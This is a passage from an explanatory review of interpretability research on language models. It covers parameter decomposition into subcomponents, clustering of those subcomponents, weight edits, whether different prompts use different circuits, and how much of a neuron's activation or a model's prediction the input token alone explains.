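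Gemini 3.1 Pro, a language model from Google, labeled each of the 10,000 most active pieces in about eight words, based on 30 examples and statistics about the tokens involved. These labels are imperfect. For example, the labels for two query pieces omit that the pieces depend mainly on position and are active just after the first token.

### A detector for "it is"

Two pieces can also detect a combination of tokens that neither could detect alone. To decide how much attention the current position t pays to an earlier position s, a head multiplies the vector at t by its query matrix and the vector at s by its key matrix, then takes the dot product of the results. If we write both matrices as sums of subcomponents, this score becomes a sum over all pairs of a query piece and a key piece. Each pair contributes

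(V_Q · x_t) × (U_Q · R U_K) × (V_K · x_s)

The first factor is how strongly the query piece responds to the current position, and the last factor is how strongly the key piece responds to the earlier position. The middle factor measures how well the two pieces fit together in that head. R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the positions.

Because the factors multiply, a pair has a large effect only if both pieces respond. Suppose a query piece responds to "is" with a strength of 4 and to "ran" with 0.1, a key piece responds to "it" with 3 and to "she" with 0.1, and the middle factor is 0.5. The contributions to the attention score would be:

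| | Current token "is" | Current token "ran" |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier token "it" | 6.0 | 0.15 |
| Earlier token "she" | 0.2 | 0.005 |

Bushnaq and colleagues found a real pair of this kind in layer 1. Query 308 responds to many copula verbs, such as "is", "was", "seems" and "remain", which link a subject to a description. But this response usually affects the model's output only when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb. In "she is" or "they are", query 308 still responds strongly, but its causal importance is usually zero.

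This is because query 308 has to be paired with a matching key. Its best match is key 218, the piece for "it", mostly in one of the layer's six heads and less so in a second. When the model reads "is" after "it", the two pieces direct attention from the verb back to the pronoun. "It" also occurs in phrases such as "lost it", and "is" occurs after all kinds of subjects, so neither word alone identifies the construction.

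A second key piece, 485, has a similar function. It responds most strongly to "there" but also to "here" and "it", and together with query 308 it detects "there is" and "here are". In "make it probable", the pair with key 218 directs attention to "it", but the pair with key 485 does not. Both key pieces tend to be important together with the same four value pieces, but a fifth is associated only with key 485, so what the head copies may also differ slightly.

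The detector is only a rough test of grammar. It responds to both the "it" in "It is unusual", which refers to nothing, and the one in "It is mine", which refers to an object. Sometimes it even connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The researchers described this part of the circuit well but left open how later layers use the information.

How well a subcomponent groups by token depends on whether one looks at its activation or its importance. Query 308's activation depends largely on the input token, and a list of copula verbs would predict it well. The list would be much worse at predicting when the subcomponent is important, because that depends on an earlier word.

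### Joining pieces across matrices

A mechanism can involve several matrices, while a subcomponent belongs to only one. SPD's authors grouped subcomponents by hand in toy models where they knew the right answer. Bushnaq and colleagues added an automatic method based on minimum description length, the principle that the best grouping is the one that allows the shortest description of the data. They calculate the cost as

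L = Σ s_i (log₂ k + α r_i)

Here k is the number of groups, and s_i is the number of positions where the model needs group i, meaning that at least one of the group's subcomponents has an importance above 0.01. The group's total rank, r_i, is roughly the number of subcomponents in it. The first term is the number of bits needed to name one group out of k. The second is the length of the description of the group's contents, weighted by α.

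Suppose there are 1,024 groups, so that naming one takes 10 bits, and α is 3. Two subcomponents are each important at 100 positions. Separately, they cost 2 × 100 × (10 + 3) = 2,600 bits. Whether merging them helps depends on how often they are important together:

| Positions where both are important | Positions where the merged group is needed | Cost of the merged group | Merge? |
|---|---|---|---|
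| 90 | 110 | 110 × (10 + 6) = 1,760 | Yes |
| 10 | 190 | 190 × (10 + 6) = 3,040 | No |

Having one fewer group also slightly shortens the names of the others. If every group were needed at 100 positions, this would save another 144 bits, which is not enough to change either answer.

The search proceeds in four steps:

1. Put every subcomponent in its own group.
2. For every pair of groups, calculate how much merging them would change the cost, and rank the pairs from best to worst.
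3. Choose a pair at random, with a strong preference for the top of the ranking, and merge it. The best pair has a probability of about 18%, and the top five together have about 63%.
4. Repeat until there is only one group, then go back to the point where further merging stopped lowering the cost.

The random choice helps the search avoid getting stuck with a grouping that no single merge would improve but that isn't the best overall.

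In a study of how the model closes brackets, the clustering method joined a value piece in layer 1 with two in layer 2. All three are important mainly on opening angle brackets, so the group is tied to an input token across two layers. But Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used the clustering, because most subcomponents were interpretable by themselves. They also didn't tune α carefully.

The method can miss attention pieces that work together because it counts only how often pieces are important at the same position. In "it is", key 218 is important at "it" and query 308 at "is", so the method is unlikely to group them, even though together they form a detector.

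Another option is to group subcomponents by gradients, as some researchers have done with predictions. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner expected a measure based on output gradients to work better than coactivation, which is how often subcomponents are important together. Instead, coactivation worked better in models with published mechanisms. It also did better than two other measures on the 67-million-parameter model.

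Bushnaq and colleagues also decomposed a two-layer model trained on SimpleStories, a much narrower collection of text. Its subcomponents and the connections between them were cleaner than those in the four-layer model. Since both the text and the number of layers differed, we can't tell which was responsible. As in the larger model, the decomposition left extra capacity unused instead of splitting the subcomponents further.

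### Changing single subcomponents

If a subcomponent is a working part of the model, changing it should have a specific effect. Christensen and Smith tested this in GPT-2 small with an extended version of SPD. They decomposed the model using only two sentences, one saying that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf. The decomposition had 96 active subcomponents. In the first feed-forward block, two were active only on "obe" (the second part of "Kobe") and "Bryant", and one was active only on "Woods".

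When the researchers removed the matching directions from the original weights, the probability of the right sport fell substantially for that athlete but was largely unaffected for the other. For Kobe Bryant, the effect was greatest when they removed a direction for each of the two tokens. The model still answered "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, so the change affected recall from athlete to sport but not from sport to athlete.

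Two sentences aren't enough to justify calling these the "basketball" and "golf" subcomponents. The "golf" group could be defined by the input token "Woods", the predicted token "golf", or the fact that connects them. Other golfers' names, or other facts about Tiger Woods, would help separate these possibilities. A small dataset also leaves most of the model unused, and a decomposition could use this spare capacity to build a new circuit instead of finding the existing one. Christensen and Smith tried to prevent this by replacing only some of the layers at a time during training.

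Bushnaq and colleagues edited one of the four-layer model's pieces, which were learned from much more text. They chose a subcomponent that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but not on ordinary colons. When they changed its writing direction to point to the letter "o", the model began to complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit needed no training, but LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that adds small trainable matrices to a model, had fewer side effects when trained on 947 examples. The researchers had also chosen a behaviour that few subcomponents seemed to handle.

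One of the method's developers later tried to make the same model unable to predict German while preserving its English. The first attempt rescaled 16 subcomponents and often ruined the model's French, Spanish and Italian too. Most of the 16 were labeled as being about foreign languages in general, and only one, a value piece in the last layer, had a label that mentioned German alone. The second attempt therefore trained only the factor by which the model multiplies this piece.

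With only about four German tokens as training data, this raised the prediction error on German to about 10.8 nats, no better than uniform guessing. The error on English rose by less than 0.1. LoRA needed 32 tokens to do the same and usually made predictions worse in the other languages. The comparison is somewhat unfair to LoRA, because the decomposition had already used a lot of German text to find the piece.

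The edit left French and Spanish almost unaffected but not Italian. A closer look suggested that the piece also responds to Italian, so its label was too narrow. The most effective factor was negative, so the edit reversed the piece's contribution instead of removing it. Because reversing it can push the model towards wrong predictions, the test shows how much harm this piece can do to German but not how much the intact model depends on it.

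## Whether different tokens use different circuits

To see whether a model handles two tokens differently from start to finish, we can find the circuit for prompts with one token, swap in the other token, find the circuit again, and compare the two. Suppose a model completes "Ann and Tom met, and Tom gave the keys to" with "Ann", and we find a different circuit when we use rarer names. The model may work out the answer differently for rare names. It may also work it out the same way, and the search may have found another of several interchangeable circuits.

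*All Circuits Lead to Rome* gives a mathematical reason why such circuits exist. If the model behaves roughly linearly, each connection adds a fixed amount to the right answer's lead over other answers. Suppose four connections add 3, 2, 2 and 1, and a lead of 4 is enough. The connections that add 3 and 1 are then sufficient, and so are the two that add 2, although the two pairs share no connections. The number of possible combinations grows so fast with the size of the model that many of them must have nearly equal sums.

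### Measuring how similar two circuits are

To compare circuits, researchers turn each one into a list of the parts it includes. The list can contain either nodes (heads and feed-forward blocks) or the edges between them. The Jaccard similarity of two lists is the number of parts in both, divided by the number in at least one. Here are two invented circuits:

| Edge | Circuit 1 | Circuit 2 |
|---|---|---|
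| Head 1 to head 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Head 2 to head 3 | Yes | No |
| Head 2 to head 4 | No | Yes |
| Head 3 to head 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Head 4 to output | Yes | Yes |

Both circuits use the same four heads, so their node similarity is 1. They share three of the five edges, so their edge similarity is 0.6.

The similarity score also depends on circuit size. Two circuits that each contain a random 5% of a model's edges have a similarity of about 0.03, but this rises to about 0.18 if each contains a random 30%. If a 50-edge circuit lies entirely inside a 100-edge circuit, their similarity is only 0.5.

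Jaccard similarity compares only the structure of two circuits. To find out whether they differ in function, one can run a transfer test, which ablates everything outside the circuit found on one set of prompts and checks whether that circuit still gives the right answers on the other set.

### A circuit for every prompt

Franco and colleagues made the most detailed structural comparison, tracing a separate circuit for each of 3,000 prompts in the style of "Ann and Tom". They used 15 sentence templates, each with two orders of the names, and filled each combination with 100 sets of names, places and objects.

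Their method, ACC++, explains why each head attends where it does, using a single run of the model:

1. Start with the components that directly raise the score of the right name.
2. For each attention head among them, split the vectors it compares into the contributions of earlier components. Then split each contribution along the pairs of directions that the head uses to match one position with another.
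3. Estimate how much each piece adds to the head's attention weight, and remove the pieces from largest to smallest until the weight falls below a threshold. With 20 positions to choose from, the threshold is 0.125, or two and a half times an equal share.
4. Record the removed pieces as edges, and repeat the process for the heads that produced them.

An edge in these circuits therefore specifies both which two components communicate and along which direction. GPT-2 small has 156 possible nodes and 10,296 possible edges, but 658,944 possible combinations of an edge and a direction. Franco and colleagues calculated the Jaccard distance (one minus the similarity) between each pair of circuits. They then clustered the circuits by repeatedly merging the two groups with the smallest average distance between them.

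In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into two families by name order, with no clear groups by template within either family. Pythia-160M, where wording matters more, had many smaller families and no consistent split by name order. In Gemma-2 2B, neither name order nor template separated the circuits cleanly. The families were clearer when the lists included directions than when they contained only nodes.

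The split in GPT-2 small seems to reflect two ways of finding the name. In "Tom and Ann met, and Tom gave the keys to", the correct name, Ann, comes second. In a typical circuit for this order, four heads mark that name as the second item of a pair, and head 9 in layer 9 attends to it because of the mark. When the correct name comes first, this mark doesn't help, and the same head relies on more general signs of parallel structure. The head's input signals in the two cases have a negative cosine similarity. However, language models wrote these descriptions of the signals, and only 63% of the signals sampled in GPT-2 small passed a statistical test of whether their description fits.

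A single extra word can also change a circuit. Franco and colleagues compared two prompts in Pythia-160M, one about people "working at" a place and one about people "commuting to" a place. The second prompt contains "to" twice, before the place and before the missing name. Its circuit uses head 5 in layer 4 at the later "to", apparently to mark it as the one that introduces a recipient. The head responds to a word, but the circuit needs it there only because that word occurs twice.

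Translating a prompt changes nearly every token, but mGPT, a multilingual model, used mostly the same heads and feed-forward blocks for prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The circuits grouped first by name order and only then by language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits (the correlation between circuit distance and a measure of language distance was 0.88), though there were only six language pairs. The model thus seems to reuse the same components for different words but send partly different signals between those components.

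Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found an even sharper split on another task, subject-verb agreement. They found a circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 prompts. The prompt templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits in the same group and almost none between the groups. They conclude that there may be no single circuit that covers a whole task, because a task can be phrased in unlimited ways.

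Neither study systematically tested whether circuits from one family work on prompts from another. The evidence about head 9 suggests that the mechanism changes with name order, but low overlap alone would not show this, because interchangeable components could also produce it.

### One circuit for several mechanisms

Circuit discovery can also hide differences between prompts, because most methods average each edge's score over many prompts and return one circuit for the whole set. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested such methods on sets that mix prompts from two different tasks.

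In Llama-3.1-8B, they mixed additions such as "10 + 50 =" with prompts that state which object is in which box and then ask about one of the boxes. Each circuit contained 5% of the model's edges. The scores are faithfulness, the share of the intact model's preference for the right answer that the circuit recovers:

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
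| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both, mixed equally | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixture works on both tasks. It combines two mechanisms, which is visible in its edges but not in its scores. Of its edges, 28% belong to both single-task circuits, 15% only to the addition circuit, 55% only to the box circuit, and 2% to neither.

Rai and colleagues then looked for similar differences within a task. They wrote variants of four tasks that changed the sentence structure, the complexity or the type of word, such as single letters in place of names. They tested 136 pairs of variants in three models, and counted a transfer as failed if the loss of faithfulness was larger than one would expect from random variation between prompts:

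| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving an object to a person | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Ten of the pairs come from GPT-2 small, the only small model in the study. Of these, three transferred in both directions, six in one direction, and one in neither.

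Many of the failures involve position. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. Both sets of questions use the same kind of words and rule, and differ only in the position of the object the model has to find.

#### Clustering before looking for a circuit

To avoid mixing mechanisms, Rai and colleagues group the prompts first and then find a circuit for each group. Their method, DCD-Cluster, does this without knowing which task a prompt belongs to:

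1. Calculate the attribution of every edge for each prompt.
2. Keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total, and record only whether each edge is in the set. If four edges account for 60%, 39%, 0.7% and 0.3%, only the first two stay.
3. Compress each list to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation.
4. Group the prompts with k-means. A statistic that compares the clusters with those in structureless data sets the number of groups.

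Researchers applied a clustering method to GPT-2 small, using a mixture of prompts that give an object to a person and prompts that continue a repeated sequence. The method found seven clusters, each with prompts from only one task. The circuits for the sequence clusters had high faithfulness on sequence prompts and near-zero faithfulness on almost all the others, and the circuits for the giving clusters showed the reverse pattern. When the researchers split the prompts at random instead, every group's circuit worked on both tasks. The clusters therefore match the human task labels and reflect a difference in which circuits work on each task.

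The match is weaker within a task. The four clusters for giving an object partly followed the variants: one had prompts with three people, one had prompts with two, and two had prompts with letters in place of names. But only one of the two letter clusters had a circuit that worked best on letters. The clusters for repeated sequences didn't follow sequence length at all.

Rai and colleagues also applied the method to the seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred, this time fixing the number of clusters in advance. Between 87% and 100% of the prompts fell into a cluster dominated by one variant, compared with 50% by chance. The circuits of these clusters showed a clear functional split for four of the seven pairs, compared with two for random groups. For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping. Different attribution patterns can suggest where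 a mechanism changes, but a transfer test is still necessary.

### Changing only how common the words are

All these comparisons change the form of the prompt, the task or the type of word. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the task and the form fixed and changes only how common the words are. Each prompt consists of five random words, a sixth, ten others, and then the first five again. Whichever words are used, the model has to repeat the sixth.

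The researchers sorted whole lowercase words into four non-overlapping frequency bands, with 703 words per band and the same mix of word lengths in each. A fifth condition, the control, used words from all four bands. They extracted three circuits per condition from each of five Pythia models, 75 in total, using ACDC. This method removes an edge if replacing its signal with one from a scrambled prompt hardly changes the prediction.

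In the following table, accuracy is how often a circuit by itself predicts the right word:

| Model | Similarity, same band | Similarity, different bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
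| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

Circuits from different frequency bands differ slightly more than circuits from the same band, and the gap is statistically reliable in all five models. But most of the variation is unrelated to frequency. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits for the same band have a similarity of only 0.385, but each does almost as well on the other's prompts as on its own. Pythia-70M is a weaker test because the intact model often fails too. Its accuracy is 30% on the rarest of the four bands and 67% on the most common.

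Bayat Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialisation because the circuits look specialised for certain words but do the same job. They argue that ACDC has to select from interchangeable edges, and that small differences in the prompts determine which ones it selects.

#### How strong the evidence is

One result at first seems to contradict this. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92.1% accurate on the more common words, but circuits from the more common bands were only 71.7% accurate on the rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to size, because the circuits for rarer words contain more edges, including most of those in the circuits for common words. A repeat of the experiment with subject-verb agreement supports this explanation. In that task, circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger, and the difference in accuracy reversed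 in four of the five models.

Another test started with a core of edges found in all five conditions and added the edges said to be specific to one band. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on that band and by 0.733 on the others, so 97% of the benefit carried over. Across the five models, this share ranged from 81% to 97%. However, in every model the improvement equals the entire gap between the core and the full circuit, while in a separate analysis, edges specific to one band added almost nothing. The test therefore seems to have added all the edges outside the core, many of which several bands share. That would make the high transfer less surprising.

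The researchers also copied the whole residual stream at the last token from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied prompt at least 94% of the time. That figure is for the layer where copying worked best, which is in roughly the last fifth of each model. By then, the stream may already contain a nearly finished prediction, so the copy could succeed even if the model had computed the two answers differently.

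The strongest support comes from a control experiment that tested whether these methods can detect two mechanisms when they exist. The researchers trained small four-layer models to follow one of two rules, copying from the prompt or answering from a memorised table, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that copying depends on attention heads and recall from the table depends on feed-forward blocks. Circuits for the same rule had a similarity of 0.79, compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules. When tested on each other's prompts, same-rule circuits worked, but different-rule circuits chose the right one of two answers only 58% of the time. The same procedure can therefore detect a real difference, at least when it is this large.

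The model settles on its prediction later for rare words, about 78% to 90% of the way through the layers, compared with 61% to 72% for common words. The cause is unknown. It could involve the rare-token neurons that other studies found in the last layers, since late feed-forward blocks contribute slightly more for rare words.

### Shared components, different neurons

Edges between whole components are a coarse unit. A feed-forward block can contain thousands of neurons, and two words could pass through the same block but use different neurons. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured how much the unit matters by comparing circuits made of heads and blocks with circuits made of single neurons, on six tasks and five models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters.

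For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they kept the 10% of units with the highest attribution. A task's circuit consists of the units that appear in at least half of these prompt circuits. Consistency is the share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. Specificity compares ablations. If removing a task's own circuit lowers accuracy by 60 points, and removing the circuits of other tasks lowers it by 45 on average, the specificity gap is 15 points. They used two attribution methods, EAP-IG, which averages gradients over several steps, and RelP:

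| Unit | Attribution method | Consistency (median) | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

The same components recur across the prompts of a task, but also across tasks. Removing the components for addition damages answers to science questions about as much as removing the components for science questions does. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belong to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of these are feed-forward blocks. By contrast, removing a task's neurons mostly harms that task, but few of the same neurons recur from prompt to prompt.

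A small, stable group of neurons, such as the neuron community for "an", could exist even in a model where neuron consistency is below 5%. A prompt's circuit contains 10% of the model's neurons, which is between 23,000 and 35,000 in these models, so 3.9% of a circuit is still about 900 to 1,400 neurons. Many of the rest probably have little effect and were included only because the circuit is so large.

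Some of the variation between prompts could come from their words. If many neurons respond to particular tokens, two additions with different numbers should involve different neurons. Consistency was higher for tasks about logical expressions and copying colours, which would fit this explanation because both probably use a small set of words. But Li and Subramani didn't compare prompts that share tokens with prompts that don't.

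Sparse autoencoder features did not solve the problem. In Gemma-2-2B, feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

The attribution method also affected the circuits more than the task did. Circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average component-level similarity of 0.56, while the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had a similarity of only 0.23. Similarities from studies that use different methods are therefore hard to compare.

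### Why the studies seem to disagree

Bayat Makou and colleagues found one mechanism behind many circuits, while Franco, Rai, Wu and their colleagues found signs of several mechanisms within one task. Structural similarity can't settle the matter, as the results with transfer tests show:

| Circuits compared | Edge similarity | Do they work on each other's prompts? |
|---|---|---|
| Copying and memorised table, small test models | 0.21 | No |
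| Different frequency bands, Pythia-1.4B | 0.37 | Mostly |
| Same frequency band, Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | Yes |
| Task variants, neither transfers (median) | 0.45 | No |
| Task variants, both transfer (median) | 0.54 | Yes |
| Task variants, only one transfers (median) | 0.55 | In one direction |

The circuits in Pythia-1.4B are almost interchangeable, even though they overlap less than the circuits of the task variants that fail to transfer in either direction. The rows differ in model, method and circuit size, but even among the task variants, overlap is practically the same whether transfer works one way or both ways.

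A better explanation is that the studies changed different things. In the copying task, new words leave the rule and all the positions unchanged. When Franco and colleagues reversed the names, or Rai and colleagues asked about the eighth object instead of the first, a method that worked before might no longer find the answer. The results agree where the tasks are similar. Rai and colleagues' sequence task is also a form of copying, and all nine of its pairs transferred in both directions. Subject-verb agreement also fits. Wu and colleagues found almost no overlap between two groups of templates in GPT-2 small. Bayat Makou and colleagues, who kept the template fixed and varied noun frequency, found similarities of 0.54 to 0.84 in Pythia and broad transfer.

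Part of the disagreement is about interpretation. If a circuit for rare words works on common words but not the other way round, Bayat Makou and colleagues interpret the two circuits as the same mechanism at different sizes. Rai and colleagues take such a result as a sign that one mechanism contains the other or that the two partly overlap. Their circuits all had the same number of edges, so size can't explain the 86 one-way transfers in their study.

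The evidence suggests that, at the level of whole components, putting a different word in the same place usually doesn't require a different circuit, while rearranging the prompt sometimes does. The evidence about individual words is much weaker, because each frequency band contains hundreds of words, and a circuit averaged over all of them can't show whether one word has its own circuit. The edges also cover all positions at once and connect whole heads and blocks, so these circuits wouldn't reveal a difference between neurons in the same block. To look for such a difference, researchers could change a single word in an otherwise fixed prompt, find a neuron circuit for each version, and test whether each circuit works for the other word.

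## How much the token alone explains

We can measure how closely a neuron follows its input token by testing how well we can predict its activation from that token alone. We can test a model's predictions the same way, since they may depend mostly on the last token or on everything that came before it.

### The token's share of the variance

If a is the activation and t is the input token, the share of the activation's variance that the token explains is

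Var(E[a | t]) / Var(a)

Here E[a | t] is the average activation on token t. The share is 1 if the token fully determines the neuron's activation, and 0 if the average activation is the same for every token.

Suppose a text contains only two tokens, each of which occurs twice:

| Input token | Activations | Average |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 4, 2 | 3 |
| table | 1, 1 | 1 |

The four activations have a mean of 2 and a variance of (4 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1.5. If we replace each activation with its token's average, we get 3, 3, 1 and 1, which have a variance of 1. The token therefore explains 1/1.5, or 67%, of the variance. The rest comes from the difference between the two occurrences of "dog", which must be due to their context or position.

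Gurnee and colleagues used the same measure to sort neurons into families, but with a yes-or-no label instead of the whole vocabulary. The share also equals the square of the correlation between the activations and the token averages, which is 0.82 in this example.

A neuron with a high share could be active on thousands of tokens, with a different fixed level for each, so it isn't necessarily a token detector. A high share also doesn't prove that the neuron responds to the token itself. For example, a neuron that detects "United" one position back would be active on most occurrences of "States", so the input token would predict its activation well even though the neuron doesn't respond to that token.

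Rare tokens inflate the share of a neuron's variance that the token seems to explain. If a token occurs only once, the neuron's average activation for that token is the same as its single activation, so the token seems to explain it perfectly. For a neuron whose activation has nothing to do with the token, the expected share is (K − 1)/(N − 1) in a text with N positions and K distinct tokens. With 1,000 positions and 400 distinct tokens, that is about 40%.

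The solution is to calculate the averages on one text and test them on another. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the predictions' mean squared error to the variance. If the token is irrelevant and each average comes from n occurrences, the expected score is about −1/n, so the neuron no longer looks selective. Tokens that are missing from the first text need a substitute, such as the neuron's overall average.

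### Lookup tables

OpenAI used a baseline of this kind when it had GPT-4 explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) say that comparing against it helped them find many of their less obvious neurons, including some that respond to similes. If an explanation such as "fires on forms of the word dog" predicts a neuron's activations no better than a lookup table of token averages does, it has captured nothing about the context.

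In *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe a table that stores a neuron's average activation for each token. They compared it with GPT-4's usual explanations and with explanations that GPT-4 wrote from the table's top entries. Scores were generally low and fell with depth. In layer 10, on a mixture of random passages and passages that strongly activate the neuron, GPT-4's usual explanations had an average correlation of only 0.147 with the real activations, which corresponds to about 2% of the variance.

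Foote and colleagues' lookup table predicted only whether a neuron would fire, so its scores don't measure a share of variance. The scores also fell with depth.

In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained a single sparse autoencoder on the residual streams of all of a model's layers. They measured how much the layer in which a feature is active varies, and found that about 1% to 10% of this variance remains within a single occurrence of a token. They report this as the variance that individual tokens explain, but it does not measure how much of a feature's activation depends on the token.

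Suppose a feature is active only in layer 2 at one position and only in layer 8 at another. The layer varies between the two positions but not within either, so the figure would be zero. The low percentages therefore mean that a feature tends to be active in a narrow range of layers at any one position, and that this range differs between positions. They don't show whether the difference comes from the word or from its context.

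### How close a model is to a bigram table

A bigram table lists how often each pair of adjacent tokens, or bigram, occurs, so it can predict the next token from the input token alone. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, compared several models with such a table by correlating each model's surprisal, which is its loss on each token, with the table's.

In Pythia-70M, the correlation was 0.74, so the table accounts for about 54% of the variance in the model's surprisal. In Pythia-1B, the correlation was 0.63, so the table accounts for about 40%. This supports the suspicion that smaller models rely more on the nearest token. But some of the agreement would exist anyway, because any sensible predictor assigns higher surprisal to rare words than to common ones.

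Chang and Bergen then asked whether a model contains a small set of weights that works like a bigram table by itself. They searched for one in three steps:

1. Freeze the model's weights and multiply each one by a mask, a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5.
2. Train the masks so that the model's output matches the bigram table, with a penalty on the average size of the masks.
3. Gradually push the masks towards 0 or 1, then round them. The weights with a mask of 1 form the bigram subnetwork.

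The embedding tables and the normalisation weights always stay in place. Chang and Bergen repeated the search with penalties of different strengths. The table below shows the subnetwork with the highest correlation and, for the models they studied more closely, a much sparser one that does nearly as well:

| Model | Full model | Best subnetwork | Sparse subnetwork | Weights in the sparse one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
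| Pythia-70M | 0.737 | 0.961 | | |
| Pythia-160M | 0.690 | 0.964 | 0.953 | 8.5% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.650 | 0.983 | | |
| Pythia-1B | 0.632 | 0.987 | 0.959 | 0.17% |
| GPT-2 small | 0.624 | 0.979 | 0.952 | 1.1% |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.582 | 0.985 | | |
| GPT-2 large | 0.583 | 0.986 | 0.946 | 0.10% |

The paper's headline figure of less than 0.2% of the parameters holds only for the two larger models. The percentages also leave out the embedding tables, which every subnetwork uses in full. In Pythia-1B, the sparse subnetwork has 1.4 million weights, but the tables have about 200 million.

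In all the models, the correlation levels off at roughly 10 million weights, so a bigram subnetwork takes up a larger part of a smaller model. Chang and Bergen didn't test Pythia-14M, but it has only 1.2 million weights outside its embedding tables, so it could well use a large part of its capacity for bigram prediction.

#### Where the subnetwork is and what it does

The first feed-forward block contains more of the subnetwork's weights than any other block. This is consistent with GPT-2, where single-word neurons are concentrated in the first layers. In the fully trained Pythia-1B, 82% of the subnetwork's weights are in feed-forward blocks and 18% are in attention.

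Chang and Bergen studied the first layer's effect by fitting linear maps from the residual stream after each layer to the stream at the start and end of the model. They calculated the typical angle by which each map rotates a vector. In GPT-2 large, the first layer raises this angle from 0 to 56 degrees for maps to the start and lowers it from 71 to 46 degrees for maps to the end. The stream thus shifts early from representing the current token toward predicting the next one.

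The bigram subnetworks reproduce this turn, while random subnetworks of the same size mostly don't. The turn also comes earlier than one might expect from the results on OPT, where Voita and colleagues found detectors that promote likely next words in many layers.

#### Removing the subnetwork

When Chang and Bergen set the bigram subnetwork to zero and kept everything else, the models produced incoherent text that repeated a single common token. Removing a random set of weights, with the same number from each part of the model, had almost no effect.

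They also searched for the small set of weights that best reproduces the full model's predictions. Removing this set did about as much damage as removing the bigram subnetwork, and sometimes less, even though it has more weights. The two sets also share many weights. In Pythia-1B, 38% of the bigram subnetwork is in the other set, 15 times as much as expected by chance. When they limited the search to very few weights, the result was closer to a bigram table than to the original model, so bigram prediction seems to be an efficient use of a small number of weights.

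However, the damage is too general to show that these weights are only for bigrams. If they were, a model without them should still be able to use context, for example to repeat a name from earlier in the text, but it can hardly do anything. More likely, later layers depend on what the first layer does to the residual stream, whether or not a prediction needs context. Chang and Bergen don't claim that the full model first makes a bigram prediction and then corrects it.

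The search for masks is also powerful enough to find bigram subnetworks in models that never learned any. Chang and Bergen tested this with no penalty on the size of the masks:

| What lies between the embedding tables | Embedding tables | Pythia-160M | Pythia-1B | GPT-2 small, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork of trained weights | Trained | 0.964 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
| Subnetwork of random weights | Trained | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.974 |
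| Subnetwork of random weights | Random | 0.787 | 0.896 | 0.759 |
| A fitted linear map | Trained | 0.615 | 0.936 | 0.921 |
| Nothing | Trained | 0.305 | 0.628 | 0.680 |

In both Pythia models, subnetworks chosen from random weights work as well as those chosen from trained weights when the embedding tables are trained. Choosing which weights to keep is a form of training, and the tables already contain much of the information about which tokens follow which others. A high correlation is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned a bigram circuit. The ablation results and the overlap with the other set of weights are better evidence that the subnetwork matters.

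The last row shows that in the retrained GPT-2 small, the tables alone have a correlation of 0.680 with the bigram table, the same as the full model's. We therefore can't take the 54% for Pythia-70M as the share of its computation that depends only on the input token.

### First-layer neurons that respond to context

The token alone is not enough to explain even the first layer, where we would most expect it to be. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) found many neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 small that respond to the topic or style of the surrounding text.

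In the "dog" example, a first-layer neuron's input was the sum of a score for the token and a term for what attention had added. Gibson found a way to estimate most of the second term from the weights. When a first-layer head looks back from a given token, the weight it assigns to position i is approximately

p_i c(x_i) / Σ p_j c(x_j)

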